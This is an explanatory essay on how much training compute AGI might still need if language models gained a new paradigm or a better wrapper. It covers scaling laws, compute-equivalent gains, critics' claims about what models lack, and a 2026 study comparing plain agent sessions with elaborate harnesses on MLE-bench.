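# How much scale would AGI still need if language models got a new paradigm or a better wrapper?

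## What does it mean for an improvement to reduce the scale AGI needs?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The leading candidates for reaching it are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of their progress has come from scale, which means training bigger models on more text with more computing power. Some forecasters expect further scaling to be enough. Others expect AGI to need a new way of training, a new kind of model, or a better program around existing models. Such an improvement could reduce the computing power AGI needs, perhaps slightly, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Measuring the reduction requires a unit and some care about what the improvement does.

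### How a language model uses computing

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous quantity of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. In one common form, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for example by testing whether code runs correctly or a proof is valid, and training reinforces whatever led to the good ones. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. When the finished model answers a question, the network runs once for every token of the reply, and the computing this takes is called inference compute.

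The unit of compute throughout is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) approximates total training FLOP as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest estimate for any model so far is about 1,600 times that, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to the research data site Our World in Data. The true record may be higher, since about half of the notable models it lists have no estimate, including many of the newest.

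Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives each of these estimates a 90% range, which is a factor of 3 either way for those labeled confident, 10 for likely and 31 for speculative. A fivefold saving in computing would matter a lot commercially, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about how much computing some existing models took.

### Where the bar for AGI stands

Shortly after GPT-6 Astra came out, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. If they are right, AGI needs no additional scale.

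Other definitions of AGI lead to different answers. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) compares this definition with rival ones and reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. A system with those scores falls short of "virtually all cognitive work", however good it is at mathematics.

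*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead asks whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities with equal weight, and gives GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. It deliberately leaves out specialised job knowledge, so its target is human-level AI rather than AI that could run an economy. These definitions can't be ranked from easier to harder, because a system might do most paid work and still fail the Hendrycks test through a bad memory, or pass that test without knowing enough to do a tax lawyer's job. Each threshold has its own compute requirement, so two forecasters who disagree about "the scale AGI needs" may have different systems in mind.

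### The scaling law

What makes the question tractable at all is that prediction quality improves with training compute in a fairly regular way. Researchers measure prediction quality by the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. For the best model that one can train with a given amount of compute, the usual formula is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

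Here C is training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the resulting loss. E is a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face. The positive constant A sets the size of the loss above the floor, and the positive exponent α sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. Each time compute grows tenfold, the loss above the floor falls by the same percentage.

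One can turn the formula round and ask how much compute a target loss requires. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, do this for any resource, and for compute the result is

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

so that halving the loss above the floor multiplies the compute by 2^(1/α). Small exponents make this brutal. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for an exponent of about 1/6, which makes the price of a halving 64 times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a fit of 0.065, and at that value a halving costs about 43,000 times the compute. The two fits put the floor in different places, so the halvings are not quite the same achievement, but that is part of the trouble: the floor and the exponent have to come out of the same data. In a related law for model size, *On the origin of neural scaling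 laws* (2026) shows that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

The straight line may also bend. The same *Logarithmic-time Schedules* data fit better with two slopes, about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones, than with one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model, valid for the range of data it was fitted to.

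### Paradigm changes, wrappers and a common unit

A paradigm change is a new learning algorithm, architecture or training method. The standard example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM after 2017 and is the architecture of today's language models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer lets each token use information directly from all the earlier ones.

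A wrapper is a program that calls an unchanged model repeatedly, gives it tools or keeps its notes. Many sources call it a "scaffold" or "harness". For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with the same parameters and an adapter that preserved its reasoning state from one request to the next.

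To compare such different improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the improvement and then with it. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that the unimproved method would need to reach the better score. If a wrapper lifts a model to the level of an unwrapped model with five times the training compute, its gain is 5.

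Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the gain in software efficiency multiplied by the physical training compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP with software five times as efficient has an effective compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, relative to the older software. By most estimates, software has become several times more efficient each year, though the error bars are very wide.

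The unit is useful and a bit treacherous. Four warnings matter when the target is AGI.

- A gain belongs to a task. By the estimate of Davidson and colleagues, training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction-following tests and nothing at all on many other language benchmarks. Nobody should divide the compute requirement for AGI by 3,900 on that account.
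- Gains overlap. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, combined a set of improvements, they measured a gain of 7.9, where multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7.
- A gain is relative to a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same run of progress can look exponential against one older method and flat against another.
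- Some savings only help followers. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can cut the small model's training compute thirtyfold or more. But Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer at the frontier go beyond the frontier, because somebody has to train the large model first.

### A constant saving, a steeper curve, or a barrier removed

Suppose the current method would need 10^29 FLOP to reach AGI, and the largest training run so far used 10^27, which is close to the real record. The gap would be a factor of 100.

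The simplest kind of improvement makes every run perform as if it had m times the compute, where m is a constant. C in the scaling law becomes mC, so the compute needed to reach any target falls by a factor of m.

| Constant gain | Compute AGI would then need | Compared with the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^29 FLOP | 100 times as much |
| 5-fold | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 20 times as much |
| 100-fold | 10^27 FLOP | The same |
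| 1,000-fold | 10^26 FLOP | A tenth as much |

With the 1,000-fold gain in the bottom row, 10^26 FLOP would have been enough for AGI. Developers would already have used ten times that much compute on a single run, so they would have had enough chips and lacked only the idea.

With a constant gain, the answer to "how much scale is still needed?" is a single number, and a small experiment can find it because the gain is the same at every size. There is some reason to think many improvements work this way. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports that in models for translation, language, images and speech, better architectures shifted the error curve without changing its exponent. Liu and Gore hypothesize that generic features of today's models fix the exponents and that changes in data or design move only the constants, though they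 leave room for a different class of model with better exponents. Even small changes in the constant are worth having. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering the constant A by a tenth cuts the compute needed for a given loss almost in half.

If an improvement made the curve steeper (a larger α), its gain would vary with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical method whose gain is 2-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000-fold at 10^25 FLOP.

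Continue the invented case. Let the new method have an exponent 1.25 times the old one and the same floor, and let the two curves cross at 10^19 FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain for a new-method run of size C:

gain = (C / 10^19)^(1.25 − 1)

The gain is about 3 at 10^21 FLOP, 10 at 10^23, and 100 at 10^27, which is just enough to close the gap. A laboratory that tested the method at 10^21 and assumed the gain was constant would conclude that AGI still needed about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, some thirty times the largest run. That estimate would be about thirty times too high. If the laboratory had tested at 10^17 instead, it would have found the new method about three times worse than the old one, and might well have dropped it.

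*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes experiments that show this pattern, in which some improvements hurt small models but caught up with the baseline as the models grew. A benefit can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites work on data filtering which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all. When an improvement changes the slope, the answer to "how much scale?" is therefore a curve, and anyone quoting a single value from it has to state the size it applies to and how far that size is beyond the measurements.

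An improvement could also remove a barrier that no amount of compute would overcome. Hestness and colleagues saw a limited version of such a barrier when they trained a translation model of fixed size on increasing amounts of data. The error levelled off at a value that reflected the model's limited capacity, and a bigger model lowered it further. A barrier to AGI would remain even if the model, the data and the compute all grew together.

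Lack of long-term memory may be an example of such a barrier. A model that keeps its parameters fixed after training and starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones cannot remember last week's work, whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^36. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's. This example does not prove that a barrier exists, because it covers only two models and a wrapper that saves notes might work around the problem.

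If there is a barrier, no finite value of C reaches the target by the old method, so the invented figure of 10^29 FLOP does not exist. The compute-equivalent gain of whatever removes the barrier is then infinite or, more sensibly, undefined. AGI could still need a lot of compute after the barrier is removed. The old curve doesn't show how much the new method needs, which might be 10^24 or 10^30 FLOP. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* likewise distinguishes huge efficiency gains from a paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much growth in effective compute.

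Nobody knows the true requirement in any of these cases. The scaling law predicts loss, and no one has established what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI. Even if researchers agreed on a target loss, uncertainty about the exponent would make the compute estimate uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The invented example only shows how a saving would change a requirement.

### Training, inference and data can move in opposite directions

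"Scale" can also mean several things, and an improvement that lowers one may raise another. Chinchilla performed better than an earlier model, Gopher, using the same training compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to generate each token.

The Chinchilla result suggests that the best use of a training budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train many models far above this ratio, spending more on training than the models' performance strictly requires, to get small models that are cheap to run. Wrappers tend to need little or no extra training, but in the survey by Davidson and colleagues some techniques made each answer at least a hundred times as expensive.

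An improvement can also reduce the need for data without reducing the need for compute. Liu and Gore suspect that pretraining runs short of training steps before it runs short of unique text, in which case further passes over the same text could replace new text. That would ease a shortage of data but leave the compute requirement unchanged. A new paradigm that learned more from each example might need less data but more compute, if it had to do far more arithmetic on each one.

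## What, if anything, do current language models lack that more scale would not supply?

Several prominent researchers think language models lack something that AGI needs and more scale would not supply. If they are right, nobody can estimate the compute AGI needs by extrapolating current scaling trends. They disagree about whether the missing piece is the ability to keep learning, a model of the physical world, symbolic reasoning, or the ability to learn a new task from little experience. Some of their predictions have been far more accurate than others, and judging them requires some idea of what models can do now.

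### The state of models in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, which came out in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. These gains show that present methods still had a lot of room to improve, but they don't show that extra scale caused the improvement, because Anthropic's comparison leaves out the training compute of both versions.

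The ability to do AI research is another useful measure, because an AI that had it might find any missing ingredient. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But they failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex inference code, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

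Progress on one kind of work is also a surprisingly poor guide to progress on another. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar game worlds, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 points on its general index, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

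### Learning that stops when training stops

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that language models fall short because they stop learning once they leave the laboratory. Their reasoning, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every fixed approximation of it will be wrong somewhere, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximation. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

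This is the most convincing candidate for a real barrier, because a larger training run can't supply facts that arose after it ended.

Sutton and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material wipes out old skills, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, 2024) tested that algorithm on networks trained on long sequences of tasks. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn anything new. The algorithm prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to fresh random values. One of the larger networks was an 18-layer image classifier with around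 ten million parameters, about 100,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter target. Losing the ability to learn new things is also a different problem from forgetting old ones, so Sutton's claim about forgetting extrapolates from results on a different problem and in much smaller networks.

Jerry Tworek came to a similar view at OpenAI. He had believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece needed for AGI, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. Sina's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) sets out why he changed his mind. Researchers design training tasks around the skills they want and then test on similar tasks, so scores keep rising. But users bring vague, shifting problems that nobody anticipated. When a model fails in a new way, people at the laboratory collect examples and train it again, so on Tworek's account they do most of the learning.

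He says models can adapt in two ways after deployment, but considers both inadequate. One is to put new information into the prompt. This is flexible and damages nothing, but the space is limited and the lesson is lost when the session ends or the text is compressed. The other is to keep adjusting the parameters, which makes a lasting change but can destroy existing skills and tends to need a lot of data. Tworek and Rohan Anil, formerly one of the pretraining leads for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to look for a third way, an architecture with the learning procedure built into it. Reinforcement learning would be only part of that procedure. People learn to kick a ball by trying, missing and adjusting, much as a reinforcement learner does, but they learn mathematics by comparing definitions and thinking ideas through, often with no outside reward. Tworek and Anil listed requirements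 for such a system in August 2026, but the list gives no basis for estimating how much compute the system would need.

Anil has a separate complaint about depth. A transformer usually has between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, and information passes through each of them once before the model produces a token. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, since every extra token brings another pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can do up to a million layers of computation in sequence. Anil regards this as a slow, compute-heavy patch, but it works, so his complaint is about efficiency.

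### World models and symbols

A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, has long argued that learning to predict text won't produce a good one. He proposes training on video and other sensory data with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the video into an abstract representation, and a second network learns to predict the representation of hidden parts of the video. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves. To act, it predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

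The best-known demonstration is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from LeCun's time at Meta. The researchers trained a model of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which is impressively little. With no further training, the model controlled robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects. That is still far from doing virtually all cognitive work, and Fable 5.2's sharp improvement on simulated robotics suggests that language models could still gain physical skill.

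LeCun made stronger claims earlier, and they have done badly. In 2022 he said that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. He also argued that generating one token after another is doomed for long answers. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer irretrievably astray, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

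P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the formula gives a 10,000-token answer about one chance in 22,000 of containing no errors. The formula is right if errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, but models now notice and repair many of their own mistakes. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 working on ambiguous engineering problems for days, which would be next to impossible if those assumptions held.

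The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models lack explicit symbols (variables, rules and structured records of the world), which a hybrid system would combine with neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models. He was referring to the notes Astra kept while playing ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model recorded objects, controls and multi-step plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went.

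Astra's notes support Marcus's view that symbols are useful. But they pose a problem for the stronger view that language models need a separate symbolic component, because a language model apparently invented the symbols it needed. Marcus stresses that outsiders don't know how Astra works internally or how robust the ability is, so both sides can claim the result for now.

A much smaller experiment tests the symbolic half on its own. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. Given a few examples of a puzzle, AlexNot looks for programs that describe them compactly, using an evolutionary search guided by pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, at $0.000035 per task. When Case and Danger combined it with the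 neural system that won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI. Their result suggests that symbolic search can save a great deal of compute on small, cleanly defined puzzles, but it doesn't show whether the search would save any on messier work.

### Learning a new task from little experience

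François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, cares less about what a system can do than about how efficiently it learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This threshold differs from doing virtually all cognitive work. A system could pass most professional exams and still not meet ARC Prize's definition if it needed a million examples to learn a skill that a person can learn from three.

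Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Very small models have done surprisingly well on puzzles of this type. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to *Less is More* by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, whose Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters. The model starts with a rough answer and a scratchpad of numbers, then repeatedly runs the same two-layer network over them, improving the answer each time. This looping amounts to hundreds of layers of sequential computation. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of DeepSeek's R1, a language model with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters.

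The tiny model shows that repeated computation can replace many parameters when the task is narrow. That doesn't justify dividing the compute for AGI by 100,000, because the model trains only on ARC puzzles, whereas R1 can also write code and discuss history. Large models also caught up later, with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reaching about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be harder to beat because the system has to work out even the goal of each game (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The Decoder reported at the launch in March that people with no preparation had solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a common failure, in which the models understood a local effect but drew the wrong conclusion from it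 about how the game worked. By early September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% and Astra 62.7%.

The scoring rule exaggerates the speed of this rise somewhat. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* describes a squared penalty for wasted actions. If a person needs h actions and the AI needs a, then

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as humans would score about 8%, and one that used 1.26 times as many would score 63%. Cutting the number of actions by a factor of less than three could therefore raise the score about eightfold. In practice, ARC Prize sees more all-or-nothing results, in which a leading model either works out a game's mechanics and plays about as efficiently as people, or fails to work them out.

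Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected humans to keep using actions more efficiently than AI, but that advantage lasted less than six months. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. With the adapter that preserved its reasoning, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. Chollet responded that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward. In 2024, he had argued that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

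Astra needed few actions inside each ARC-AGI-3 game, but only after one of the largest training runs in history. The result shows that heavy training of a language model, by whatever mixture of methods OpenAI used, can produce quick adaptation to new games. It doesn't address the gap between the data that people and models need over a lifetime of learning. It does bear on continual learning. The adapter brought the score close to 100% with the same parameters, so a better memory outside the model was enough for a task as short as a game. It is much less clear whether a wrapper can do the same for a job that lasts a year.

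### The case that present methods are enough

People who expect present methods to suffice can point out that later models keep doing things critics said language models couldn't do. When GPT-5.5 came out, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was already promising larger leaps, while a growing number of researchers called the approach a dead end. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed several tests that the new model had effectively exhausted. At the launch, Brockman announced "Welcome to the AGI era", which Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads as a claim about history more than a measurement.

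A more careful version of the argument doesn't assume that AGI has already arrived. Even if AGI requires a new idea, existing models might help researchers find it. An agent that completes 46% of half-day research tasks makes each attempt at a new architecture less work, and researchers don't need to know in advance which idea will succeed. On this view, current models do lack something, but researchers will find it fairly soon.

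The record of failed predictions is good evidence against the particular claims that failed, but weaker evidence about the claims that remain, partly because "present methods" keep changing. Large-scale reinforcement learning and long reasoning were added to pretraining, so a skeptic who said in 2022 that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough was not obviously wrong. OpenAI has also published too little about Astra for outsiders to tell how much of its improvement came from scale.

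Astra exhausted ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) and ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test), and a program can check success on all three. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Astra's rating fell by about 80 points. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. An obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs an automatic checker, and nobody has one that can recognize a good business strategy.

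However, Fable 5.2 more than doubled the previous release's score on freelance projects, which are less tidy than mathematics problems. These projects still come with a brief and a definite end, though, and the model's work fell short of the professional's on nearly 59% of them.

Other doubts remain. ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI because its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). At the end of 2024, Marcus bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not master most of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. In early September, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. That may already be out of date, because AI has since advanced very quickly at one of the tasks, turning ordinary written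 proofs into a form computers can check.

Some of these disputes should soon be easier to settle. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI in 2027 to beat any game on Steam and to fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. If language models do both, the claim that they can't acquire world models will have little support left. If they fail at both after another year of heavy investment, LeCun's case will look much stronger.

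### Which claims assert a barrier?

Surveys of expert opinion don't separate barriers from inefficiencies. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Voss attributes the doubts to diminishing returns in hardware efficiency and in good training data. Those are reasons to think that scaling will become too expensive, not that it could never work. The respondents also answered a year before ARC-AGI-3 existed, and some might revise their views, as Chollet has.

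The individual claims are easier to sort.

| Missing ingredient | What the claim asserts | Where the evidence leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (Sutton and Javed, Tworek) | A barrier | A barrier for a model with fixed parameters and no outside memory; nobody knows how far notes and retraining get around it |
| Computing depth (Anil) | A barrier within a single pass | An inefficiency once the model writes out its reasoning |
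| World models (LeCun) | A barrier for models that learn from text | The boldest versions have failed; a claim about needing less data for physical skills survives |
| Symbolic components (Marcus) | A barrier to reliability | Undecided, since Astra produces symbols but outsiders can't say how robustly |
| Efficient adaptation (Chollet) | An inefficiency, by his own definition of intelligence | Largely overcome in closed games, untested in open-ended work |
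| Open-ended work (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan) | A gap, without saying which kind | An inefficiency if skills transfer from checkable tasks or human judgment can supply the reward; otherwise possibly a barrier |

Most of the items on this list are claims that language models are inefficient, though some began as stronger claims. For these items, a finite compute-equivalent gain exists in principle, so scale and new ideas can substitute for each other. Continual learning is the main exception, and the obstacle there may have little to do with the amount of compute.

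The leading developers have enough compute to train models every night on the day's work, but they lack a method that reliably turns a day's experience into lasting skill without damaging what the model already knows. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters worked in an office and trained every night on 10 million tokens of that day's experience. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so each night would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and a year about 2 × 10^22. Ten thousand such models, each with its own copy of the parameters, would need about 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, roughly a quarter of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Replaying old material to prevent forgetting might multiply that several times, but these developers could supply that much compute today.

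## How much can a wrapper add to a model, and can training replace it?

If wrappers could do for every kind of work what the adapter did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, AGI might need no more training compute. In most controlled comparisons from 2026, wrappers add much less than that, especially to strong models. There are exceptions, though, and in some experiments researchers failed to train a wrapper's benefit into a model of the same size.

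### What a wrapper does

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It can't open a file or run a program. A wrapper gives it these abilities by means of a loop. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, describe how the loop works when a model repairs a bug:

1. The wrapper sends the model its instructions, the bug report and a list of available tools.
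2. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, for example to run the tests.
3. The wrapper runs the tests in a sealed-off environment and adds the output to the record of the conversation.
4. The wrapper sends the whole record back, and the model makes its next request.
5. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or steps.

The model has to reread the entire record at every step, so it reads far more than it writes. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a set of programming tasks, Qwen3.7-Max read about 4 million tokens per task and wrote about 47,000.

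More elaborate wrappers add other parts to this loop:

- **Search.** The wrapper collects several attempts and decides which one to develop further.
- **Checking.** A program tests each answer, or the same model grades it in a separate call.
- **Memory.** The wrapper saves notes, or shortens the record when it gets too long for the model to read.
- **Several agents.** One copy of the model hands out parts of the job to other copies, or several copies work side by side and exchange messages.

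### The hope of 2023

The best-known early example was AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 split it into smaller tasks, browse the web and manage files. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* describes the aim as getting the model to prompt itself, so that a person doesn't have to at each stage.

Some people hoped that programs like this would quickly turn existing models into general agents, perhaps even AGI. According to *What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, that had not happened, and nobody knew the approach's limits. The programs probably fell short partly because GPT-4 came out before developers began training models heavily for this kind of loop.

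Later in 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute such additions were worth. They considered five kinds: tools, prompting techniques, scaffolding (programs that organize the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it), methods for choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for further training. The last kind changes the model's parameters, so it isn't a wrapper in the sense used here. Most of the additions were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the tasks they helped with, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

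Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had used about 20 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Such comparisons are possible only where someone has published results for a larger plain model that the improved one can beat. GPT-3 was also an inefficiently trained baseline. It was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla results suggest about 20, so a better-trained plain model might have matched Toolformer with much less compute than GPT-3 used.

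There was even less evidence for wrappers that act as agents. Two of the three entries under scaffolding had too little data for any estimate. The third, an agent called LATS, had an estimated gain of more than 10 on a set of short coding problems, and it made each answer about 80 times as expensive. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they left open whether the gains would grow or shrink with larger models.

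### One plain session against elaborate wrappers

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. The test used MLE-bench, a collection of past contests from the website Kaggle in which competitors build machine-learning systems, for example to recognize individual whales in photographs. An agent wins a medal if its entry would have earned one in the contest. In each comparison, every wrapper got the same model, hardware (one A100 graphics processor) and amount of time. Most of the experiments used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

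The study first tested direct access to the computer. In the chat version, the model got a description of the task and the data and had to write a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the wrapper sent back the error message. With direct access, the model could open the files, run code and fix its own mistakes. Both versions had six hours. Direct access produced by far the largest improvement in the study, and even the fairly small model Gemma 4 benefited.

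Next they chained such sessions together for 24 hours under four search rules: continue from the latest attempt, continue from the best one, balance promising attempts against neglected ones, or start afresh every time. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest average gap between two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

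Then they removed the search program. The model worked in a single 24-hour session, with a few simple tools for submitting entries, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. It won medals significantly more often this way than with any of the four search rules.

Finally, they added more agents to the plain session and tested each version on 14 of the harder contests.

| Version | Medal rate with the entry the agents chose | Medal rate with their best entry in hindsight |
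|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| With delegation to helper agents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three sessions in parallel | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three in parallel, exchanging messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of the additions significantly improved the results. The three communicating agents (last row) produced a medal-winning entry in 53.0% of cases but submitted one in only 33.3%. Most of the loss came from choosing badly among their own entries, so better checking might have recovered much of it.

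Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published wrappers built for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of the contests, while the best of the four wrappers won medals in 47.1%. No published wrapper significantly beat the plain session with any frontier model. Only the weaker Gemma 4 31B did better on average with a published wrapper, an elaborate one called MLEvolve, and even then the intervals overlapped. On NatureBench, a set of research tasks, the wrapper AiScientist and the plain session practically tied with Kimi K3, at 27.1% and 26.7%.

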